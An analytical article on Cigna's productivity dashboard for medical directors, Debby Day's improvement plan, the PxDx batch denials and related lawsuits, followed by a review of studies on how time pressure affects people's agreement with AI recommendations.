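These examples come from Day's memory, and a reviewer is likely to remember the most striking mistakes. There is no public data on how common the mistakes were. But a fellow medical director also complained, writing to Day that the overseas nurses' reports were "messes".

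Such errors are easy to miss, as the neck ultrasound shows. Refusing to pay for a neck scan is reasonable if nothing is wrong with the patient's neck, so a doctor who read only the nurse's recommendation would probably have agreed with it. The doctor would have had to check the underlying records to see that the case involved a hip. Day said she read those records, along with guidelines and medical studies, and cleared fewer cases than many of her peers as a result.

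### The dashboard and the improvement plan

Cigna's monthly dashboard let more than 70 medical directors compare their case totals with their colleagues'. One of Day's managers called it the "productivity dashboard" in a written evaluation of her work.

Cigna's handle time for a prior authorization was four minutes, similar to its other handle times. In early 2022, it allotted four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision and two to five minutes for most drug requests. Day said other medical directors messaged her that they could not do the cases well in four minutes.

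Cigna had used a dashboard for years, but Day said that by 2019 it counted for more in doctors' evaluations. She questioned this in emails to her managers that February. Her boss replied that everyone understood some cases took longer, and that the company had tried to allow for this "in the allotment allowed for certain cases". That wording fits the former doctors' description of handle times as maximums better than Cigna's description of them as averages, although one manager's choice of words is weak evidence. The distinction matters less once managers compare doctors with the average, because slower doctors then have a reason to speed up.

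In the same email, Day's boss wrote that "transaction volume" was a factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Day replied that some of the newer doctors were "quite terrified of the 'counting'" and were asking how Cigna measured quality.

By October 2020, Cigna had put Day on a performance improvement plan. She had to raise her "productivity level", a percentage on the dashboard, to at least 70% or risk dismissal. She refused to change how she worked and took the matter to human resources in December. An employee there replied that her supervisor appreciated her attention to detail but that there were "metrics in place that he must hold everyone to".

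Day also recorded a call with her boss about her score. He told her "nobody's asking you not to do quality work" but "we need to get your productivity up". Cigna objected that he did not know about the recording and was in California, where recording a private call requires everyone's consent. Day said she was in North Carolina, where one person's consent is enough.

Cigna did not dismiss her. She became depressed, worked part-time for several months in 2021, and retired in 2022. A third of her peers scored lower than she did in January 2022, and a quarter did in February.

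### How the score works

Cigna would not tell the reporters how it calculated the percentage, so they looked for a formula that reproduced it. They multiplied the number of cases of each type by the handle time for that type, added up the results, and divided by the time the doctor had worked:

score = (cases of type 1 × handle time 1 + cases of type 2 × handle time 2 + …) ÷ minutes worked

A doctor's productivity score is their credited time divided by the length of the workday. Credited time is how long the doctor's cases would have taken at Cigna's handle times. Suppose that in an eight-hour day, or 480 minutes, a doctor decides 50 prior authorizations, 20 hospital discharges and 23 drug requests, with handle times of 4, 4.5 and 2 minutes per case, respectively. The doctor is credited with 200, 90 and 46 minutes, or 336 minutes altogether. Dividing by 480 gives a score of 70%, the level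 Cigna required of Day.

The formula reproduced the scores of 87% of the doctors on the dashboard. For all but one of the others, it came within one or two percentage points. A wrong formula would be very unlikely to match the scores of so many doctors with different workloads. Cigna said the formula may be inaccurate but did not explain how.

The table covers a 480-minute day spent entirely on prior authorizations, with a handle time of four minutes. Using only one type of case makes the effect of working more slowly easier to see.

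| Minutes spent per case | Cases decided | Credited minutes | Score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 160 | 640 | 133% |
| 4 | 120 | 480 | 100% |
| 5.7 | 84 | 336 | 70% |
| 8 | 60 | 240 | 50% |
| 10 | 48 | 192 | 40% |
| 12 | 40 | 160 | 33% |

A doctor could therefore meet Day's target while spending an average of 5.7 minutes on each case. At 12 minutes a case, roughly the pace in the Aetna testimony, a doctor would score less than half the target. Some of Cigna's doctors scored above 100%, so they cleared cases faster than the handle times.

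The 5.7 minutes is also a best case, since it assumes the doctor spends the whole workday deciding cases. Cigna's description of the metric suggests that meetings and training count as time worked. A doctor who spent an hour on those would have seven hours to decide the same 84 cases, or five minutes each.

An average of 5.7 minutes leaves room for some long reviews. A doctor who decides four cases out of five in three minutes each has about 16.6 minutes for the fifth. That allows about 17 longer reviews over a full day, which seems reasonable if most requests are routine. At a score of 100%, the fifth case would get only eight minutes.

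But the doctor has to know which case needs extra time. Some are obviously complicated, such as a long file about a rare cancer. The mistakes Day described were in files that could have looked routine, so finding them meant reading the records even when nothing seemed wrong. A doctor who takes eight minutes to read each file properly scores 50%, regardless of how many errors turn up.

It is unclear whether PxDx denials counted towards the score. If they did, and if their handle time was 1.2 seconds, a batch of 50 would have earned one minute of credit. A doctor who signed the batch in ten seconds, as one former Cigna doctor recalled doing, would have gained 50 seconds for other cases. Under those assumptions, signing many PxDx denials would have made it easier to reach 70%, and might explain some of the scores above 100%.

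### What Cigna says the score measures

Cigna rejects the name "productivity score". It told the reporters that the figure compared the time a medical director spent on tasks involving medical judgment with the time spent on other work, such as internal meetings. It also said that transaction volume shows "the amount of work done, not the speed at which it is done".

The formula partly supports this explanation. If handle times are true averages, multiplying them by the number of cases estimates how long the cases took a typical doctor. Dividing that estimate by hours worked gives the share of the day spent on cases. The median score was slightly above 70%, which would mean a typical medical director spent about 70% of the day deciding cases and the rest on other work, such as meetings and training. That is believable, and a company could use the figure to work out how many doctors it needs.

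For an individual doctor, though, the figure can be badly wrong as a measure of how the day was spent, because it divides an amount of work by hours and so measures speed. A doctor who spends all day on prior authorizations, taking ten minutes on each, spends 100% of the time on medical judgment but scores 40%. A doctor who works at exactly the average pace but sits in meetings for most of the day could get the same score. Some scores also exceed 100%, which is impossible for a share of working time, although unrecorded overtime could account for a few of them.

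Cigna said it used the dashboard primarily to make sure it had enough medical directors, not to evaluate their performance or track how fast they worked. It later added that when a doctor was a "significant outlier", managers might use the metric as "one data point" when discussing the difference. But Day's improvement plan set her a target on the dashboard, and she could lose her job if she missed it. Cigna also showed 70 doctors each other's totals, which it didn't need to do for staffing.

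The 70% target was slightly below the median, so a little under half of the medical directors may have been missing it. Cigna still said that it put Day on the plan "to help her meet the most basic standards to support patient care". Her 2020 score is not public, and she may have been much further behind then than in early 2022. Cigna may also have had other reasons for the plan, since it says it judges productivity on a range of factors beyond one spreadsheet. But the emails and the recorded call that Rucker and Armstrong quote are about her pace.

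Cigna replied that the reporters' copy of the dashboard was "inaccurate," which is hard to reconcile with how well the formula worked. If someone had miscopied the case counts or the hours, the calculation should have failed for many of the doctors. Cigna may have meant, for example, that the copy was an early draft or a superseded version, which could still be internally consistent.

The company also called Day a "disgruntled former employee" whose view did not accurately represent the work of its medical directors. It said she had raised her concerns through internal ethics channels and that "there was no wrongdoing found". She did have a grievance, but what her managers put in writing supports much of her account of the target and the pressure to meet it. Two other former medical directors, whom the reporters found without her help, also said the dashboard showed that Cigna valued speed.

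### What the score leaves out

The formula gives doctors the same credit for a correct denial, a mistaken denial or an approval if the cases are of the same type. When Day worked out that the injury was to a hip, she received no more credit than she would have for accepting the nurse's recommendation, and the extra time lowered her score.

One such case has little effect on a doctor's dashboard score, but regularly taking extra time lowers it substantially. If a doctor who normally scores 70% on cases allotted four minutes spends an extra 20 minutes on one file, they complete three or four fewer cases, and their score falls by about three percentage points for the day and a fraction of a point for the month. Spending ten extra minutes on every fifth case would raise the doctor's average time from 5.7 minutes to 7.7 and cut the score from 70% to 52%.

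Day told her managers that the company was not measuring quality. She said that she and others asked how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions, but nobody would tell them. Cigna decides its members' internal appeals, so it should be able to count the reversals for each doctor. The count would miss mistaken approvals and any mistaken denials that no one appealed, but it could help distinguish a doctor whose low productivity score reflected careful work from one who was simply slow.

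Cigna may have checked quality in some other way. It told the reporters that it expects "thorough, objective, independent and accurate reviews", but their article does not describe how Cigna checked for this. Day said that when her bosses contacted her, they talked only about how long she took.

Employers in other industries measure output too, and a company with more than 70 medical directors has good reason to notice if one of them decides far fewer cases than the others. Patients also benefit from quick answers, and Cigna pointed out that prior authorization requests are often urgent. But measuring speed without also measuring mistakes is dangerous. Walgreens stopped using speed in its pharmacists' performance reviews in 2022, after allegations that this could lead to dangerous errors.

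### Whether denying is faster than approving

Day told the reporters, "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers." She said that when a nurse recommended a denial, the nurse also wrote the justification, which a doctor could simply paste in. She and another former medical director said people at Cigna called this "click and close". A former Cigna doctor who asked not to be named also said that denying was far quicker than approving, for the same reason.

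Cigna denies that its doctors have an incentive to review more claims, and said that if they did, "it would be far quicker to approve all claims". It argued that a denial takes longer because the doctor has to look more deeply at the clinical data and draft a letter, and may also need to consult a senior clinical director or telephone the patient's physician. Cigna added that it does not let medical directors "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation, that it had never heard of "click and close", and that it would not tolerate such behaviour.

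Whether it is faster to approve or deny a request depends on whether it arrives with a recommendation. Without one, the doctor can approve it with one click but has to find and write down a reason to deny it, so Cigna's argument is right in that case. But if a nurse has already found a reason for denial and written the text, the doctor can agree in a moment. To approve the request, the doctor has to work out why the nurse was wrong, which may mean reading the whole record.

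Day's files were mostly of the second kind, because nurses could approve the easy requests themselves. A doctor who accepted the recommendations in those files would mostly issue denials. Cigna's argument may still have applied to files where the nurse was unsure and had not drafted a denial.

Cigna's comparison with approving everything also leaves out the consequences. A doctor who accepted every nurse's recommendation would contradict nobody, but one who approved every request would overrule nurses all day and spend money that the plan might not owe. A manager would presumably notice before long.

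Doctors earn the same credit for approving a claim as for denying it, so the score favours whichever decision is quicker. In Day's work, that usually meant agreeing with the nurse. If an insurer instead sent its doctors drafted approvals and asked them to find reasons to refuse, the same formula could push them towards approving claims.

PxDx let doctors agree to a denial even faster, because the mismatched codes supplied the reason and doctors did not have to paste in a nurse's text.

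Cigna could probably settle the disagreement about prior authorization from its own records. If handle times are the average time its doctors took, Cigna must have measured or estimated how long their decisions took. Separate averages for approvals and denials, in cases where a nurse had recommended denial, would show who is right. Figures on how often the doctors overruled the nurses would also help.

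### Whether the score affected pay

Cigna told the reporters it was "false" to say that it tied medical directors' pay, in cash or stock, to denials or to how long they spent on cases. Day's boss had written in 2019 that transaction volume was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards.

These statements may not contradict each other. Volume is the number of cases a doctor approves or denies, so a bonus for volume is not a bonus for denials or, strictly speaking, for a short handle time. But a doctor with fixed working hours can increase volume mainly by spending less time on each case. Cigna's denial, as the reporters quote it, does not mention volume. Cigna may also have changed its pay rules after 2019.

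Volume was only one of several factors, and the email does not state how much it counted. If it made a difference of a few hundred dollars a year, few doctors would have changed how they worked. The threat of dismissal probably put more pressure on Day.

### What has emerged since 2024

Cigna told the reporters that the dashboard had caused "inadvertent confusion" and that it was "reassessing its use". It is unclear whether the company kept, changed or dropped the dashboard. *Cigna unveils $3B productivity initiative, including use of AI* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported in September that a new multi-year programme includes automating processes and making employees in general more efficient.

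A former Cigna employee wrote in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered that what Day described was "far from unique". The writer had left the company around the time Day joined, so the comment is not evidence about the dashboard of 2019 to 2022.

The U.S. Department of Labor has taken an interest in how insurers supervise their doctors. Timothy Hauser, a senior official there, said in an interview carried by HealthLeaders that the department was looking into whether those doctors review cases in a "fair and dispassionate" way. He was speaking about doctors who repeatedly deny mental health coverage, a different subject from Day's. Still, an inquiry into supervision could well cover productivity targets and scores.

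Cigna's witnesses have begun to testify under oath, which would be better evidence than statements to reporters. According to the *Joint Stipulation* of August 2026, lawyers in the California lawsuit questioned the first of Cigna's two corporate representatives on 21 April and had since questioned seven other Cigna witnesses. These depositions are also for a second class action about PxDx, in Connecticut. The filing does not describe the testimony.

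Both lawsuits are about PxDx, so the lawyers may not have asked about prior authorization or Day's improvement plan. They have a reason to ask about the dashboard, because its column of PxDx cases beside each doctor's name is directly relevant to how Cigna managed the sign-offs. The plaintiffs proposed to file their arguments for a class action on 29 October 2026 and could use the testimony in that filing.

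## What a reviewer needs in order to disagree

On paper, Cigna's medical directors can refuse to deny a claim. Cigna's lawyers wrote in the *Joint Scheduling Report* that doctors who agreed that a PxDx claim was medically unnecessary "could approve the denial", so a doctor who disagreed could presumably withhold approval. Doctors who review nurses' recommendations can overrule them.

But a doctor can have this power and no practical way to use it. If nothing on the screen suggests that a denial is wrong, the doctor has no reason to refuse it, even if the patient's records would show that the test was necessary. To refuse the right claims, a reviewer needs:

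- information that could change the decision
- enough time to read it
- a way to take one claim out of a batch
- no penalty for doing so
- later news of whether the decision was right

A doctor who lacks the information, the time or the means to remove a claim cannot reject its automated denial for a good reason. Penalties and missing feedback make disagreement harder but not impossible. Debby Day kept reading files closely after Cigna threatened to dismiss her, but many people would have given in. A reviewer who never hears about mistakes will probably repeat them.

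### Information and time

In PxDx, medical directors had little information that the software had not already used. Other details on the bill could occasionally matter. Under Cigna's current vitamin D policy, for example, a doctor who noticed that the patient was 70 would have grounds to refuse the denial, unless the software had already checked age. But the doctor could not see bone pain, an earlier blood test, or a chronic disease that the clinic had left off the bill.

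Medical records help only if the reviewer is willing to depart from the list because of them. The Cigna doctor who handled van Terheyden's first appeal apparently had some of his records, since the denial letter ProPublica quotes describes what they did not show. That doctor and the outside reviewer who later sided with van Terheyden probably disagreed more about how strictly to apply Cigna's criterion than about the facts.

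Reviewers also had little time. If batches contained at most 50 claims, the doctor who denied 121,000 claims in two months signed at least 2,420 batches. Spending four minutes on just one claim per batch, and leaving the rest unread, would have taken about 160 hours, nearly half of a full-time doctor's hours over that period.

Day had much better information, because she could open the patient's records and compare them with the nurse's recommendation, but she was short of time. A Cigna human resources employee summarised her complaint as saying that some cases were "very complex consisting of multiple pages to review". Speaking of days with too much work, another former medical director told Rucker and Armstrong, "Sometimes you just have to accept the nurse and click and close". A doctor in that position could have found the nurse's mistake but did not always have time to look for it.

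### Taking one claim out of a batch

Day decided requests one at a time, so she could overrule a nurse on one without affecting the others. PxDx doctors signed off on up to 50 claims at once, and it is unclear whether they could exclude a single claim from the batch.

According to Becker's, Cigna described an "individual review," which suggests doctors could treat claims differently. The former Cigna doctor who spoke to ProPublica mentioned only clicking and submitting. Neither account describes the screen, which may have had a box beside each claim or one button for the whole batch.

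With only one button, a doctor who doubted a single claim would have had to hold up the other 49 as well. Suppose the doctor was fairly sure that one claim deserved payment and the rest did not. Most doctors would sign, because signing would produce one wrong denial, while refusing would delay 49 correct ones and probably prompt a call from a manager.

A box beside each claim would solve this problem, but the doctor would also need somewhere to send the claim. The codes alone would rarely prove that the patient needed the test, so a doctor with doubts would usually want to see the records before deciding. Cigna requests records for some other claims. It has not explained whether a medical director could request them for a PxDx claim or could only pay or deny it.

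### Penalties and feedback

Cigna says that its medical directors have "no incentive" to deny claims. Even if that is true, they could still have a reason to rush. Reading carefully lowered Day's productivity score whether she approved or denied a claim, and it put her job at risk.

No former employee has publicly described Cigna punishing a doctor for refusing a PxDx denial. Refusing may have hurt a doctor indirectly, since colleagues could compare their PxDx totals. If PxDx cases counted towards the productivity score at 1.2 seconds each, which is uncertain, a doctor who spent four minutes on one would lose almost four minutes of credit, the same as deciding one fewer prior authorization.

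Day seems to have worked without feedback, since she says nobody would tell her how often appeals overturned medical directors' decisions. There is no public evidence that PxDx doctors received such feedback either. Under the federal rule for employer plans, someone else must decide the appeal, so the doctor who signed the denial would learn the result only if Cigna passed it on. At the 5% appeal rate Cigna expected, the doctor with 121,000 denials would have had about 6,000 appeals to learn from. Cigna could also have told its doctors which claims it later paid because the clinic sent a new code. Either kind of feedback could show a doctor which procedures the list handled badly, though it would not reveal mistakes that nobody challenged.

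### Cigna's argument that there is nothing to find

These conditions matter only if some of the denials deserve refusal. Cigna's fact sheet and court filings contain the parts of an argument that a closer review would be pointless:

1. The coverage policy lists the diagnoses for which a test is medically necessary.
2. The claim has none of those diagnoses.
3. The plan therefore does not cover the test, whatever the patient's file contains.
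4. So a doctor who looked for longer would make the same decision.

In its motion to dismiss the California lawsuit, Cigna also said that no plaintiff had identified a plan term that the denials violated or that would prevent Cigna from using a process like PxDx.

The argument works well for some claims, such as those for cosmetic chemical peels that a plan excludes. It may also work for the claim of Samantha Dababneh, a plaintiff. According to the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint*, her doctor ordered a vitamin D test to confirm that she had no deficiency. The complaint mentions no symptoms or illness that made a deficiency likely. Unless her records contained something more, a medical director who read them for half an hour might well have denied the claim under Cigna's policy.

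A patient can have an accepted condition even when the claim lacks an accepted code, because clinics sometimes leave out codes or choose the wrong ones. Cigna tells physicians that they can resubmit a denied claim with an updated code, which would be pointless if the first code were always correct and complete.

ICD10monitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, which defends Cigna, shows the same problem. It points out that the public does not know which diagnosis code was on van Terheyden's claim, or whether the laboratory asked his doctor for others. Without the code, nobody can tell whether Cigna's policy covered his test. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes Cigna misapplied its policy. But if the laboratory sent an incomplete code, a medical director who saw only that code could not have known whether van Terheyden qualified.

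A missing code doesn't show whether the patient needed the test, so it doesn't justify telling the patient that the test was medically unnecessary. Cigna could reasonably reply that coding is the clinic's responsibility, since the clinic has the records and can correct its bill more easily than a medical director can search for the mistake. But that would only justify a letter asking for a better code.

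The list of codes may also leave out part of the policy. In the *Joint Scheduling Report*, Cigna's lawyers referred to "diagnosis codes or other criteria" in its coverage policies. The current vitamin D policy gives medical directors discretion, which could let a doctor decide that a patient needs a test even if the diagnosis isn't listed. The list may be close to complete for some other PxDx procedures, but Cigna has not identified which.

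Even a complete list settles only what Cigna's policy covers, but the patient's rights come from the plan. The two do not necessarily match, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California noted in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The plaintiffs allege that their plans promised a decision on medical necessity "by a Medical Director". If a plan covers the care that a prudent physician would provide, and requires a doctor to decide whether a test qualifies, an unlisted diagnosis code is evidence against the claim but does not settle it. An employer could avoid this by writing the list into the plan and covering the test only for those diagnoses. The file would then be needed only to check whether the patient had one of them.

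Cigna's lawyers also conceded in the *Joint Scheduling Report* that medical directors "can and would overturn initial claim denials" if an appeal included information establishing medical necessity. Records that can reverse a denial on appeal could have prevented it at the initial review.

The better defence of PxDx is therefore that it costs less, because Cigna can decide claims quickly from the bill and look closely only at those that patients or clinics dispute. That is sensible for small claims if most people who are wrongly denied object, but Cigna expected about 95% of patients not to appeal. Some of those denials would have been correct, and clinics could fix others by sending a new code, but the process relies on patients and clinics to find mistakes that the medical director could not see.

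### What the signature adds

Cigna's argument also leaves the doctor's role unclear. If a doctor's judgement can change the result for some PxDx claims, the doctor needs the records and enough time to identify those claims. If it can't, signing the denial is not a review, because the list has already determined the result.

In its answer to the California lawsuit, Cigna admitted that it had used PxDx "to determine whether claims for certain services are medically necessary". PxDx was therefore meant to address a medical question, so Cigna cannot easily defend the speed of the sign-off by treating the denials as simple corrections to paperwork. Cigna did not admit that the software decides alone, since it describes the doctor's sign-off as part of the process.

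Cigna says its doctors do something in between. It says they check the codes, the policy and the basic claim information, and are available to discuss the decision with the treating doctor. Such a check could be useful. Even without a medical record, a doctor might notice that the list did not reflect a new policy, that the software had ignored the patient's age, or that the clinic had typed a code for the wrong part of the body.

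This kind of check still requires looking at each claim, which takes an experienced doctor perhaps 10 to 30 seconds. The case counts suggest that Cigna's busiest signers rarely had that long. The check would also miss any patient whose reason for needing the test was not on the bill.

The conversation with the treating doctor could supply the missing facts, but it happens only if that doctor calls after the denial. According to Cigna's fact sheet, the conversation is meant to let the physician, "if warranted", "resubmit the service with the correct code". In that case, the doctor supplies a different code and the software approves payment. The fact sheet does not mention a medical director approving a test for a patient who has a good clinical reason but no accepted code.

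ICD10monitor offers another interpretation of the signature. It argues that if the medical director who signed van Terheyden's denial had helped to develop the coverage policy, the denial "could certainly be attributed to that doctor", even if the doctor had not read his records. On this view, the doctor exercised medical judgement once, when deciding which diagnoses belonged on the list, and took responsibility for applying it by signing the denial.

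That role makes sense for a doctor and is probably important, since a good list prevents more mistakes than a quick look at each claim could. But it means that nobody reviewed the individual patient. It would also require the person signing to have worked on the policy, and Cigna has not claimed that its PxDx signers did. According to the complaint, Dababneh's letter was signed "Cigna Healthcare" with no doctor's name, so she could not tell who was responsible.

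### More time, more records, or neither

A higher average time per claim would not prove that Cigna's reviews were any better. If Cigna had given its doctors an hour for every PxDx claim but still shown them only the codes and the policy, the 300,000 denials would have taken about 880 doctors two months of full-time work. The doctors would have caught some typing errors and software faults, most of them in the first minute of each review, and then had nothing to read for the rest of the hour.

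If the full medical record opened automatically beside each claim but the doctor had one second to look at it, the doctor might read four words. Cigna could truthfully say that its medical directors had access to every patient's file, yet nearly all the decisions would be the same as before. A rule that only required insurers to make records available would have this weakness.

A harder case for Cigna's critics is a doctor who would have denied every claim even after reading the files. Suppose one doctor reads the files of 1,000 patients and correctly concludes that none needed the test, while another signs the same 1,000 denials without reading anything. The patients get the same decisions either way, so the second doctor's failure to read the files costs them no money.

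This supports Cigna's claim that a fast denial can be correct. But suppose 20 of the 1,000 patients needed the test. The careful doctor would probably find most of them, while the other doctor would sign all 1,000 denials again. Only the careful review protects patients against a bad list, even though it is impossible to tell apart from an unread signature when the list is right.

A reviewer needs time and records to be able to disagree with a denial, but must also be willing to disagree. A doctor who reads every file but has already decided to deny every claim offers patients no protection.

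### Why a low refusal rate would prove little

There appears to be no public figure for how often medical directors refused a PxDx denial. Cigna's 94% figure refers to claims that the software paid before any doctor was involved. The former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the spreadsheet totals were denials, but did not mention how many claims, if any, they had sent back. Cigna could presumably count the refusals from its own records.

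A low number would be hard to interpret. It could mean that the software flagged almost nothing wrongly, or that the doctors missed almost all of its mistakes. Ignoring cases where a doctor refuses a correct denial, the calculation is:

refusals = claims flagged × share flagged wrongly × share of those mistakes that doctors catch

Suppose the software flagged 300,000 claims and doctors refused 300 of the denials, or 0.1%. The table gives three invented situations that would each produce that rate.

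| Claims flagged wrongly | Mistakes that doctors catch | Refusals | Wrong denials sent to patients |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 100% | 300 | 0 |
| 1% | 10% | 300 | 2,700 |
| 10% | 1% | 300 | 29,700 |

In the top row, the list is excellent and the doctors catch every mistake. In the bottom row, almost 30,000 patients receive a wrong denial. Someone who knew only the refusal rate could not tell which row they were looking at. Nor could they tell from the rate at which medical directors overrule nurses, because a low rate could mean careful nurses or hurried doctors.

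A refusal rate of exactly zero would probably mean that the doctors were not checking the claims or had no way to refuse. Clinics often miscode their bills, so it is hard to believe that a list sorted 300,000 claims without a single mistake.

Cigna could measure how many mistakes its doctors catch by adding invented claims, with the right answers known in advance, to ordinary batches. Some would have an accepted diagnosis code that the software had flagged anyway. A doctor who read the screen would catch these. Others would have an unlisted code and a medical record showing a condition that the policy covers. A doctor could catch those only by opening the record, so no doctor would catch them if PxDx offered no way to open it.

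The test could be small. A doctor who catches at least one mistake in ten has less than a 5% chance of missing 30 in a row, so if a doctor missed all 30, Cigna could be fairly confident that the doctor was catching fewer than one in ten.

The results would also make it possible to estimate the software's errors from the refusal rate. If doctors caught 5 out of 100 planted mistakes and refused to sign 300 real denials, the software had probably flagged about 6,000 claims wrongly (300 ÷ 0.05), and about 5,700 of those denials had gone out. This estimate assumes the planted mistakes are about as easy to spot as real ones. Doctors who knew about the test might also read more carefully during it.

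Cigna has not described testing its medical directors this way. It could have tested their review of nurses' recommendations without inventing any claims, by giving ten of Day's colleagues the file with the neck ultrasound and the injured hip, having them review it in their usual time, and counting how many noticed the hip.

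## What studies show about speed and agreement with a recommendation

Researchers have run tests much like the one Cigna could run on its medical directors. They give people a series of cases with a recommendation for each, make sure some recommendations are wrong, and count how often people follow the wrong ones. Some experiments also put people under time pressure. The participants are mostly radiologists, pathologists or volunteers recruited online, and the recommendations usually come from AI. No published experiment appears to have tested insurers' own doctors.

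### Which result matters

These experiments can measure how often people reach the right answer overall, accept correct advice, and accept wrong advice. Only the rate of accepting wrong advice shows whether people have lost the ability to disagree.

Suppose a tool gives the right yes-or-no answer in 90 cases out of 100. A reviewer who accepts everything without looking gets 90 right. A careful reviewer who accepts 84 of the 90 correct recommendations and rejects 7 of the 10 wrong ones gets 91 right. Their overall scores are almost the same because the careful reviewer does better only in the 10 cases where the tool was wrong, and does slightly worse in the other 90.

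If a reviewer working alone would get 75 of 100 cases right, and the AI's recommendations are right in 90, accepting every recommendation would raise the reviewer's score by 15 points. So when a study finds that AI made hurried people more accurate, the gain may have come partly from people who accepted its recommendations without checking them.

Time limits usually make people less accurate when they work without a recommendation. In *The PERFORM Study*, medical residents answered 73% of questions about obstetric and gynaecological cases correctly with unlimited time and 50% under a time limit. They were given no recommendation, so the study did not measure their willingness to reject one.

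Even when people agree with wrong advice, they would have made some of the same mistakes without it. A good experiment therefore also collects people's answers without the advice and counts how many correct answers they change after seeing it.

### Experiments with a clock

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each session, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

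The AI reduced the average error in their estimates from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

To count how often people accepted wrong advice, the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. Participants switched to the AI's side of that line in 67 of 560 estimates. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in the other 38. Of those 38, 19 occurred under the countdown and 19 without it.

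These experts abandoned correct answers in 7% of estimates both with and without the time limit. But the study was small, and a rise from 7% to 10% could easily have gone unnoticed. The 7% also understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right.

Participants relied on the AI slightly more when they were hurried. On a scale from 0 (keeping their own earlier estimate) to 1 (fully adopting the AI's), they moved an average of 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The spoiled answers were also further from the truth under time pressure, off by 27.8 points instead of 19.4, but with 19 cases in each condition, this difference could be due to chance.

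Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, found a much larger effect in an experiment with 316 people recruited online. Participants used a set of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien, and everything they needed was on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien.

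| AI recommendation | Timer | Accuracy | Agreement with flawed advice | Seconds per alien |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | No | 66% | – | 86 |
| None | Yes | 51% | – | 44 |
| Shown first | No | 77% | 41% | 76 |
| Shown first | Yes | 74% | 59% | 41 |
| Shown after the person's own answer | No | 79% | 36% | 79 |
| Shown after the person's own answer | Yes | 76% | 44% | 55 |

When the recommendation came first, the timer raised agreement with flawed advice by 18 points but lowered accuracy by only 3, so accuracy alone would make the timer seem almost harmless. Flawed advice here means a recommendation of either the second-best medicine or a wrong one, and the accuracy score gives half marks for choosing the second-best. The researchers did not report agreement with correct advice, but it probably rose too, which would explain why accuracy fell so little.

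In a third experiment, reported in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of face photographs for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants then saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own answer.

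The system's help raised accuracy at every speed, most of all when people had only two seconds. When the system was wrong, its answer lowered their accuracy at every speed. On average, people with help still did worse than the system alone, so they would have scored higher by accepting every answer. Each participant saw only two wrong answers at each speed, so the experiment provides little evidence of how time pressure affected their ability to catch errors. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, using faces that people found easier to match, found no significant effect of time pressure.

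### When hurried people ignore the advice

Other studies have found no increase in reliance under time pressure, or even a decrease. In another experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. When the recommendation came first, they agreed with flawed advice 56% of the time with the timer and 51% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. People kept up their pace after the timer disappeared, which may have hidden some of its effect. If doctors behave the same way, a monthly productivity target could speed up their reviews even on quiet days.

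In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. The shorter limit made people less accurate if they had no automated help or saw the system's advice before inspecting the X-ray, but not if they saw the advice afterwards. Rosbach and colleagues cite this research as an example of people relying less on automation when time is short.

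Swaroop and colleagues also describe 2023 experiments by Cao and colleagues, in which people made a decision, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their minds. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the AI less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine staff, describes the same pattern in earlier research.

These results are consistent if hurried people tend to do whatever takes the least effort. They can save time by keeping an answer they have already given, or by accepting the recommendation if they see it before answering.

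At Cigna, Debby Day saw the nurses' recommendations before forming her own view, and PxDx doctors received claims that the software had already flagged for denial. The experiments in which advice came first are therefore more relevant, and they give more reason to worry about hurried reviewers, though the effect was not significant in all of them.

### What helps people catch mistakes

Doctors can follow wrong advice even when they can see the evidence themselves and have no time limit. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review, inexperienced radiologists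 rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Experience gave readers more protection against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan normal in 7 of 30 readings with the AI and 19 of 30 without it. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

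This is mildly reassuring about Cigna's board-certified medical directors. But the experienced readers in these studies judged the kind of image they knew best, while medical directors may have to rule on claims outside their specialty.

The study closest to claims review is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Participants checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which is a court ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit, and an AI advised them on each requirement. They followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes, and the correct advice helped them more than the wrong advice hurt them. Human review of an automated recommendation can therefore work for this kind of checking.

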